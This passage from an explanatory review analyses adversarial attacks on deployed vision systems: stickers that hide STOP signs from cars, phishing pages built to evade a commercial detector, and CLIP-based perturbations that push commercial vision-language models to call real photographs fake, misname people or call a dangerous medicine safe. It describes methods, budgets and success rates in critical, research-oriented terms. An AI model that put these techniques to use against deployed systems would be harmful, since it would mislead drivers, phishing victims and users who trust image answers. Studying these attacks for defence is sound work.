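| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 6.67% |

Only two combinations worked, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLO v5, both against C2's recognition of STOP signs. Each attack succeeded in all three runs but failed in all three when made on the other surrogate. Neither combination hid a speed-limit sign from C2.

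The published transfer rates mispredicted the ranking of the attacks as well as their success rates. RP2 had the lowest published rate but was completely reliable in one combination. FTE had by far the highest but never worked, although its original paper had reported success on one car of an unnamed model. A test on a single car can therefore be very misleading. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling one commercial system in real driving, which may well be true of that system but is little evidence about others.

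Three runs are too few to measure the success rate for one combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Every combination gave the same result on all three runs, so the repeats add little information, and it is safer to treat the study as 30 results than as 90. Two successes out of 30 give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 21%, if the combinations are independent. That is still far below 51.6%, though the 51.6% figure is an average over three papers that used different models and distances.

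Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales by the five listed brands, including one they didn't test, and assumes that every car of a brand behaves like the model tested, so it is better read as a generous upper estimate than as a minimum.

### Cars that remember a sign

The team then investigated why the attacks had done so badly. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one frame to the next, typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears from view. C2, C3 and C4, but not C1, stored the sign and its position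 until they had passed it.

With such a memory, the car shows a sign after recognising it a single time. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while one who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

Earlier studies had mostly reported the average share of video frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues propose two measures that take memory into account, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

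$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(f^{HA}_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - f^{AA}_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The model normally starts to recognise the sign at a distance d. The road from there to the sign is divided into n equal stretches, and f_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and needs at least time t to store a sign. It covers a distance of vt in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign, or d/(nvt) in each stretch.

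Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign, and an attack independently works half the time at each. The average success rate is 50% whether the attack hides a real sign or makes a false one appear. But the chance of hiding the real sign all five times is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, while the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 96.9%.

Measured rates vary with distance, which can make hiding even harder. These are the shares of frames in which RP2 hid a STOP sign from its own surrogate:

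| Distance to the sign | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which RP2 worked | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The average is 56.8%. At 25 mph, a car covers five metres in about 0.45 seconds. If it needs that long to store a sign, the exponent is 1 and

$$\text{SysHA} = 0.418 \times 0.100 \times 0.238 \times 0.654 \times 0.999 \times 1.000 \approx 0.0065$$

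So the chance of hiding the sign is about 0.65%. An appearing attack with the same rates would succeed every time, because it never fails in the last column. The true storage time is unknown, though one second was enough, so the study averages SysHA over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. This gives 6.6% for RP2.

The next table shows the effect on all three hiding attacks, in percent. The transfer columns are averages over six public detectors.

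| Attack | Own surrogate, average of frames | Own surrogate, SysHA | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Two of these attacks, RP2 and FTE, score higher on unfamiliar detectors than on their own surrogates when the score accounts for memory. That score multiplies success rates across stretches of road, so one very low rate makes the whole score low. On its own surrogate, each attack has one such stretch (10.0% for RP2 and 3.1% for FTE). Full access to the target's model therefore does little to prevent failure if the attack was designed to raise an average success rate.

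Memory also changes which improvements to an attack are worth making. SIB introduced a false sign with two nested patterns, one that works from far away and one that works close up. Adding this design to RP2's appearing attack raised the average over frames by 22 points, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. SIB's own appearing attack has a SysAA of 64.2% on unfamiliar detectors, about five times the figure for its hiding attack. This SysAA figure is calculated from public models, since the researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

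### Whether memory caused the failures

The average SysHA for transfer is 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars than the 39.1% average over frames is. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major factor, but their car tests offer little support for this. If memory were the main obstacle, C1, which has no such memory, should have been the easiest car to fool, but all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on C2, which has such a memory.

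The match between 12.6% and 6.67% is also weaker than it looks, because the first figure covers only STOP signs at 25 to 35 mph, while the second includes speed-limit signs and comes from tests at 5 mph. On STOP signs alone, the attacks worked in two of 12 combinations, or 17%. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with about two seconds at 30 mph. The formula gives the car more chances at low speed, so its prediction for these tests would be lower than 12.6%.

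Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one moment doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, but the sticker, the model and the light stay the same during an approach, so a pattern that works at 20 metres may be more likely to work at 15. If all five outcomes in the example with 50% chances always agreed, the probability of hiding the sign would be 50% instead of 3.1%. The two attacks that worked on C2 must have succeeded at nearly every moment of a slow approach, three times in a row, which is hard to explain if the outcomes were independent.

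The cars may have better models than the public detectors, or models that respond differently to these patterns. Maps can't explain the failures, because no map contains a temporary sign on a car-park roof. Isolating the effect of memory would require running the same car's software on the same approach with the memory on and off, which in practice only the manufacturer can do.

### What 100 phishing pages show

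Phishing pages imitate a known company's login page to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined how the makers of these pages try to get past a commercial detector. The detector applies several image classifiers to a page, each for a different task, such as recognising a logo, comparing the page's appearance or finding a form. It produces a confidence score and blocks or allows most pages automatically. It sends the uncertain ones to human analysts and learns from their decisions.

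The paper mentions no hand-written rules in this detector, but it describes them in Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines content such as nudity. Each layer can combine models and rules. An attacker whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it.

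In July 2022, the phishing detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and classified 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

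The tactics on the 100 pages were simple. The company's name was in a different style on 25 pages and missing from 16. The logo was blurry on 23, cropped on 20 and stretched on 11. The counts for all eleven tactics add up to 147, so some pages used more than one. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

The researchers didn't attack the detector or measure a transfer rate. They also didn't show that the pages got through, because an uncertain score leads to a manual check. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, refers to more than 9,000 phishing sites that "evaded" the detector, a stronger claim than the logs support.

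The sample is also poorly suited to finding successful gradient attacks. If an adversarial example made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, the page would never have entered the uncertain group. Someone inspecting a screenshot by eye could also miss a faint pattern within a small perturbation budget. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how any page was made. In the slides for a conference talk on the paper, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

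### Rare attacks and vulnerable systems

Evidence beyond these pages also suggests that gradient attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They argue mainly on economic grounds that an attacker who can get past a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to build anything more elaborate. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expense is in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not in optimising an adversarial example.

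Feedback is also hard for attackers to get. To learn whether the phishing detector has caught a page, an attacker has to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented attacks on machine-learning systems and concluded that attackers typically start by finding a way to query the model without limit. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that academic studies often give attackers access to information they would rarely have.

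This argument supports spending a limited security budget on blurred logos first. It doesn't show how often a gradient attack would succeed, because how often attackers use a method depends on their alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that blurring a logo takes one minute and works 20% of the time, while a gradient attack takes ten minutes per page and works 60% of the time. A success would take an average of five minutes with blurring and about 17 with gradients. Sensible attackers would all use blurring, so the logs would contain no gradient attacks, although the detector is three times as vulnerable to them. If the company then retrained the detector so that blurring worked only 4% of the time, a success by blurring would take 25 minutes, and gradient attacks would become the faster method.

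An optimised attack needn't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Finding no gradients in the record would therefore not rule out an optimised attack.

Researchers still cite the lack of evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue against resource-intensive defences for systems that detect network intrusions. The paper also argues that outsiders can't query those systems or see their gradients. This second reason concerns how vulnerable the systems are and is the stronger of the two, though it doesn't rule out attacks developed on a surrogate model.

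### When more components help

Transfer to a system with several models depends on how the system combines them and on whether they make the same mistakes. If three models each misclassify 400 of 1,000 adversarial examples and their errors are independent, the chance that all three misclassify the same example is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Now suppose that 300 of the images fool all three models, perhaps because the models learned similar features. Each of the other 700 has an independent one-in-seven chance of fooling each model. Every model still misreads 300 + 100 = 400 images, so a test on any one of them would give the same rate as before. But the number of images that fool all three is now

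$$300 + 700 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 302$$

The outcome for the whole system depends on its rule for combining the answers:

| The attack succeeds if it fools (invented figures) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models | 64 of 1,000 | 302 of 1,000 |
| At least two of the three | 352 of 1,000 | 339 of 1,000 |
| Any one of the three | 784 of 1,000 | 559 of 1,000 |

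A single model has a rate of 400, so a majority vote hardly helps, whether the models' errors are independent or shared. Requiring the attacker to fool all three models helps a great deal if their errors are independent, but much less if they are shared. If one failure is enough to defeat the system, adding models makes the attacker's task easier. The same applies to the cars' memory over time, because a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car looks at the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

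Errors are more likely to be independent when a system's components use different inputs. On Facebook, changing the pixels of a banned picture doesn't affect a rule about how quickly an account posts. Two classifiers that use the same pixels offer less protection, and attackers who optimize an image against several surrogate models at once are looking for errors that models share.

A rule also gives little protection if it depends on a model that the attacker has already fooled. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) studied two research systems with this weakness, PhishIntention and DynaPhish. An object detector finds the logos and forms in a screenshot, and a second model matches the logo to a list of known brands. The system then compares the page's web address with the brand's real one. Altering pixels can't change the address,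 but the rule needs a brand to check against. One of the attacks prevents the object detector from finding any object, so the system has no logo to match to a brand and can't make the comparison.

Earlier evaluations had tested the models separately and reported almost no successful attacks when the StepReLU defence was active. Roh and colleagues argue that this defence only hid the gradients. With StepReLU active, their own attacks fooled the individual models 84.1% to 95.6% of the time. Under attack, the complete pipeline caught between 3% and 33% of phishing pages. They conclude that combining models with different functions doesn't necessarily make a detector much more robust. Most of their attacks assume full access to some of the models, so the results concern how a pipeline fails and are not transfer rates. Slightly blurring each screenshot before analysis made the attacks less successful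 without harming performance on ordinary pages.

There is less evidence from deployed systems. Miao et al. (2023) examined Google's phishing-page detector, in which a page has to get past two classifiers. An evasion technique developed against the previous version still worked on one of them, so only the newer classifier could still block it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have attacked a deployed image system with its components switched off one at a time. The car study comes closest, but its comparison between cars with and without a memory shows a difference in the opposite direction from the one expected.

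## Attacks on commercial vision-language models from public image encoders

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text. Chat services, search engines and social networks now include these models, which people use to check photographs, compare products and find out what a picture shows. The models have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can't simply push a picture from one ImageNet class to another. Recent attacks instead use CLIP encoders as surrogates, and some have reported targeted success rates above 90% on commercial models.

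### From labels to vectors

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together until a picture and its caption received similar vectors. An attacker can therefore aim at anything that a picture or a phrase can express, whether or not it is a class in some data set. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, use this objective (they are a different group from the Zhang who proposed the flatness attack):

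$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{f \in E} \frac{f(x) \cdot f(g)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(g)\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{src}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x_src is the original image, and g is the goal, the image or phrase the attacker wants the model to see. E is the set of public encoders, and f(x) is the vector that encoder f produces for x. If the goal is a phrase, the matching text encoder produces its vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original image's vector is (1, 0) and the goal's is (0, 1), their similarity is 0. An attack that moves the image's vector to (0.6, 0.8) raises the similarity to 0.8 without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

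An ImageNet surrogate has no class for a particular person or for "fake news". Inkawhich and colleagues had to find a proxy class for each answer they wanted, but an attack on CLIP needs neither a shared label list nor a proxy class.

Attackers also hope that commercial models process images in a similar way to public encoders. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which attacks AI agents that store images in a long-term memory, uses CLIP surrogates because many modern encoders share CLIP's training objective. The attacker doesn't know which encoders the commercial models use, so it is an assumption that they share this objective too.

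### A standard attack on current models

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used an existing method, running ordinary PGD for 15,000 steps on several public CLIP encoders at once, with random changes to the image at each step. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in most tests, half the usual 16/255. Liu and colleagues had already attacked several surrogates at once in 2016, so the results show how well a ten-year-old approach works with newer surrogates.

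In one test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing, and moved their vectors towards the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models whether each photograph was authentic, repeating the question five times per photograph because the models don't always give the same answer, and counted how often each model called the event fake. In another test, they took photographs of ten public figures, moved each one towards each of the other nine people to make 90 adversarial images, and asked who was in each picture. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from this test because they refuse to identify people.

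| Model | Photographs called fake (40 answers) | Named the chosen person (90 images) | Failed to name the real person (90 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people. The paper describes every model except Claude Opus 4.6 as fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen was fooled in 19 of 40 answers (47.5%), which is less than half.

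The success rates on the historical photographs are weaker evidence than they appear. There are only eight photographs, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points, and repeating a question doesn't add a new picture. The attack also alters the photographs, so ChatGPT was partly right when it called the Moon-landing picture fake because it looked altered or synthetic. When Zhang and colleagues showed several models an original next to its adversarial copy and asked which had been manipulated, all of them chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be responses to the presence of an adversarial pattern rather than to its content. Testing copies aimed at an unrelated phrase, such as "teapot", would have separated these two effects, but the published table has no rates for such copies or for the unaltered photographs.

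The identity test avoids this problem because noise doesn't make a model name one particular celebrity. Even a model that guessed only among the nine other people would name the target 11% of the time, and the measured rates were two to five times as high. The untargeted rates in the last column are less informative because they include every answer that doesn't name the right person, such as "I don't know", and any photograph that the model couldn't identify before the attack.

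The identity results depended heavily on the perturbation budget. Targeted success was close to zero on all four models at 4/255, and much higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. More optimization steps also helped, mostly up to about 10,000. Beyond that, success against Gemini fell slightly, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogates. Attacks worked better between people of the same gender, and the lowest average success rate, 23%, was for photographs of men with women as the target identities. Because the test used only ten people, this difference could also reflect pose or composition.

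### Chosen pictures and failed attacks

Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures and goals for their case studies by hand. They say they meant to show a range of outcomes rather than only the successes, and they call their rates lower bounds because an attacker can try many versions in private before posting one. That is reasonable if the attacker can choose the picture, but an attacker who has to use a given picture may do worse, because some combinations of picture and goal are much harder than others. The researchers used all 90 combinations in the identity test, so they couldn't leave out difficult pairs, although they still chose the ten people and their photographs.

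Pictures with prominent text were among the hardest to attack. For photographs of medicine packages, the researchers raised the budget to 32/255, an eighth of the full colour range, and made a medicine that is dangerous during pregnancy resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called it safe every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave the correct warning. These results come from a single picture, and the change was four times as large as in the other tests.

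In tests on screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed on every model, probably because the models read the surrounding text. Altering the whole screenshot worked better. For an article whose headline didn't name its subject, Grok and Qwen named the attacker's chosen person in all five attempts. Gemini and Llama named neither that person nor the right one, and GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to answer. For a second article, whose headline did name its subject, every model except Llama named the chosen person each time. But in the screenshots, when the model was asked what the article said, it went back to the text and identified the right person.

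Long answers can also expose the attack. When Zhang and colleagues made a pair of worn-out shoes resemble a famous brand, Grok recommended them but named the brand, which would puzzle anyone looking at the picture. Attackers can ask for a one-sentence answer only if they control the question as well as the picture. The patterns are also visible in some high-resolution images, even at 8/255.

Some attacks need a smaller change to the image. The identity attacks failed at a budget of 4/255, but at that same budget, altering an image of an Apple Watch to resemble a toy led most models to recommend a cheaper competitor. The model only had to choose between two products, whereas the identity test required a particular name. Zhang and colleagues also report that adversarial images often got past commercial content filters.

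### Success as a similarity score

The best-known success rates above 90% come from a different kind of test, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Its method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. At each of 300 steps, it crops a random part of the adversarial image, enlarges the crop to full size and moves the crop's vector towards the goal image's vector. This puts details of the goal into many overlapping regions. Images made without cropping matched their goals most closely on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often, so an attacker can't use the match on the surrogates to estimate success.

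On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering resisted the attack no better, with success rates of 94% on OpenAI's o1 and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and use the same image components as the ordinary versions.

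To measure success, the researchers ask the commercial model to describe the adversarial image and, separately, the goal image. Another language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.3. Under the rating model's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but aren't highly similar.

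The choice of 0.3 as the cut-off has a large effect on the rate. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images and published the rate at several cut-offs. AnyAttack, an earlier attack, trains a network to produce the patterns.

| Similarity required | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 19.4 | 41.9 |
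| 0.5 | 61.4 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 23.4 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o falls from 86.8% to 23.4% when the cut-off is raised to 0.8. Under the scoring instructions, descriptions that score at least 0.8 have the same subject and are highly related. The cut-off also changes how the attacks compare. On GPT-4o, M-Attack is about twice as successful as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as successful at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is slightly ahead at 0.3 (21.1% to 19.4%) and slightly behind at 0.5 (4.6% to 5.5%), though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

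Li and colleagues also assigned several keywords to each goal image and counted how many of them, or similar words, appeared in the model's answer. With M-Attack, GPT-4o's answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the 100 images, at least half for 54% and all of them for 13%.

An invented example shows why these rates can't be compared with a classifier's. Suppose the original picture shows a dog on a lawn and the goal image shows a sailing boat near a lighthouse. The similarity scores are guesses at what a rating model would give:

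| Answer to the adversarial picture | Similarity above 0.3 | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Names the boat and omits the dog | Omits the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A sailing boat passing a lighthouse" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A beach with fishing nets" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "A dog next to a boat" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "A blurred abstract pattern" | No | No | No | Yes |

A targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds only if the classifier ranks the target class first out of 1,000. The similarity score gives partial credit for shared themes, as with "a beach with fishing nets", and also depends on the length and details of each model's description and on which model does the rating. An 87% success rate at a similarity cut-off of 0.3 and an 87% targeted transfer rate therefore measure different things, even if the images and the budget are the same.

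*One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores captions by the same rule, that an answer must name the boat and omit the dog. (This Zhao is not the one who tested Google Cloud Vision.) The benchmark has 3,000 images and covers only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It also counts how often one image fools a model in four tasks at once: describing the picture, detecting its objects, classifying a marked region and locating a named object. This is much stricter than averaging the four rates.

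GPT-4o and Claude were about equally vulnerable under a different success rule. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts an attack as successful when CLIP finds too little similarity between an image and the model's caption, so any sufficiently wrong description counts. It reports success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. The two models were 66 points apart in the M-Attack test, but the attack and the surrogate also differed, so the success rule may not be the only cause of the change. Still, the result shows that Claude, despite its low targeted rate, was vulnerable to attacks that only had to cause a wrong description.

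### Newer models under the same rule

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a preprint from October 2026, applies the 0.3 rule to newer models. Its attack, VISTA, first covers parts of the original picture with grey patches and queries a vision-language model about each altered picture. It then concentrates its changes on the regions that most affect the answers when covered. Eight public encoders serve as surrogates, and the budget is 16/255. In one version of the attack, the attacker puts the preliminary questions to a public model and never queries the target. In the other, the attacker puts them to the target itself, which takes 121 queries per image.

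In tests on 100 images, VISTA succeeded on 93% against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target model. Querying the target raised these rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. M-Attack did about as well on GPT-5, at 96%, but reached only 9% on Claude, so VISTA improved results mainly on the model that had resisted older attacks.

In a separate test with 50 images, VISTA succeeded against GPT-5 on 94% of them, and on 92% after JPEG compression at quality 70. That difference is one image, and the 95% interval around 94% runs from about 84% to 98%. Blurring the images by averaging neighbouring pixels lowered the rate to 56%.

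The rates again depend on the cut-off. For the version with queries, as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8, success falls from 97% to 69% to 28% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% to 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But three people who didn't know the scores judged 300 answers, and a majority of them accepted 77.7% as matching the goal, compared with 79.3% under the 0.3 cut-off. The two methods agreed on 93.7% of the answers. This is good evidence that 0.3 matches an ordinary reader's idea of a successful redirection, but it doesn't show that the answers were accurate in detail. Only 19% of those from GPT-5 contained all three keywords for the goal image.

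Of the paper's 24 figures for VISTA at the smaller budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, 23 are identical to those Li and colleagues had already published for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so those figures are unusable, and an independent team should repeat the main results before anyone relies on them. The researchers also uploaded 100 of the images by hand through the services' websites and report 92% success, surprisingly high compared with the average of 79.3% through the APIs.

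No published test appears to cover a model released in September 2026 or later. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 among its targets and uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack did in 2025.

### Similar encoders or generous scoring

Attacks on commercial models may succeed so often because the models' encoders resemble public ones, or mainly because many different wrong free-text answers count as a success. Several results help to separate these explanations.

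Generous scoring alone does not explain M-Attack's high success rate. Under the same 0.3 rule, AttackVLM, an earlier attack that uses a single CLIP encoder, succeeded on 2% of images on GPT-4o, compared with 95% for M-Attack. AttackVLM also changed the pictures slightly more, by a root mean square of about 10 levels out of 255 compared with 9. Its images therefore serve as a control for both the scoring and the damage to the picture, which Mao and colleagues' cloud tests needed. Damage of this size almost never makes GPT-4o describe the goal by accident.

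The identity test also supports the explanation that the encoders are similar, since a wrong name earns no partial credit. Results from image search engines, which don't write an answer, support it too. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of one public figure to resemble another, and Google's reverse image search returned results about the second person. This was only one example, but scoring it didn't require interpreting a description.

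Li and colleagues also tested the attack with one surrogate removed at a time. Without the largest of the three encoders, success fell from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini. Without ViT-B/32, the GPT-4o and Gemini rates changed by less than five points, but success on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%. (The 26% was measured with a slightly different step size than the 29% above.) The scoring rule was the same throughout, so it can't explain why different commercial models depended on different surrogates. A plausible reason is that each model's encoder has more in common with some public encoders than with others.

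Encoder similarity alone doesn't explain one result. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, reads images through a public CLIP encoder, so it should be about the easiest target for an attack developed on CLIP. But in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, M-Attack succeeded on 69% of images on LLaVA-1.5 and 96% on GPT-5. Part of the difference may arise because GPT-5, the better model, describes the attack's intended content more fully and consistently, which raises the similarity score.

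The perturbation may also contain a faint picture of the goal. Zhang and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them towards a short phrase about a person smoking. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure and fragments of the words. A capable model could notice such features whatever kind of encoder it has. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack works at the level of meaning and will transfer to any model whose encoder is similar enough to CLIP, but the experiment doesn't show how similar it must be.

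The attacks probably work because public and commercial encoders share features. The scoring rule explains much of the gap between a rate above 90% and the 22% to 54% for exact names, though the smaller budget in the identity test also contributed. A more direct test would show the same adversarial images to the same commercial model and ask it once for a free description and once to choose from a fixed list of 1,000 classes. The rate on the second question could be compared with a classifier's. No study appears to have run this test.

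### Whether open-weight models predict closed ones

Li and colleagues note that targeted attacks which look promising on open-weight models often fail on commercial ones. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* allows a direct comparison, because it tests the same attacks on five open-weight models and three closed ones, with the same budget and scoring rule. These are six of its nine results without queries to the target, in percent:

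| Attack | Average of five open-weight models | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 1.2 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| AnyAttack | 27.2 | 5 | 31 | 8 |
| AttackVLM, largest encoder | 33.0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| M-Attack | 54.8 | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 57.8 | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA | 69.4 | 93 | 81 | 64 |

Attack success rates on the open-weight models did not predict how high the rates would be on the closed models. An average of 54.8% on the open-weight models corresponded to 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closed models were not always harder to fool, since the three strongest attacks succeeded much more often on GPT-5 and Gemini than on the open-weight models.

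The three attacks with the highest success rates on open-weight models were also the three best on each closed model. For the other six, their order on open-weight models was a poor guide to their order on closed ones. AttackVLM with the largest encoder, for example, came fourth on the open-weight models but almost never fooled a closed one. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the open-weight average and the rate on GPT-5 is 0.89 (calculated for this report), but this mostly reflects the gap between the three strong attacks and the six weak ones. Among the six weak ones, the correlation is about −0.2.

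Zhang and colleagues' tests include one open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick. Its rates fall in the middle for both the historical photographs and the chosen names, so they would have been a fair estimate for a typical commercial model but a poor one for the most and least vulnerable models. The commercial models' order of vulnerability also changed with the task. Gemini was the easiest to fool about the historical photographs and the hardest to fool into giving a chosen name, although the two tests used different versions of it.

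None of these studies reports whether the same images fooled both open-weight and closed models. Zhang and colleagues come closest, reporting that seven of the historical photographs fooled every model at least once in five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was fooled in 15 of its 40 answers, or about two of the five attempts for each photograph that fooled it. Someone who knew that a photograph could fool Claude would still often have been wrong in predicting its next answer.

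Attack success rates on earlier versions of a commercial model predicted the rates on later versions better than results on open-weight models did. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and 96% against GPT-5, and on 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Against Claude, its success rate fell from 29% on version 3.5 and 37% on version 3.7 to 9% on Sonnet 4.6, but Claude remained by far the hardest of the three to fool. Two different teams ran these tests, each with 100 images. The pattern has exceptions, such as OpenAI's o3, where M-Attack succeeded on only 67% of images, compared with 94% on the earlier o1.
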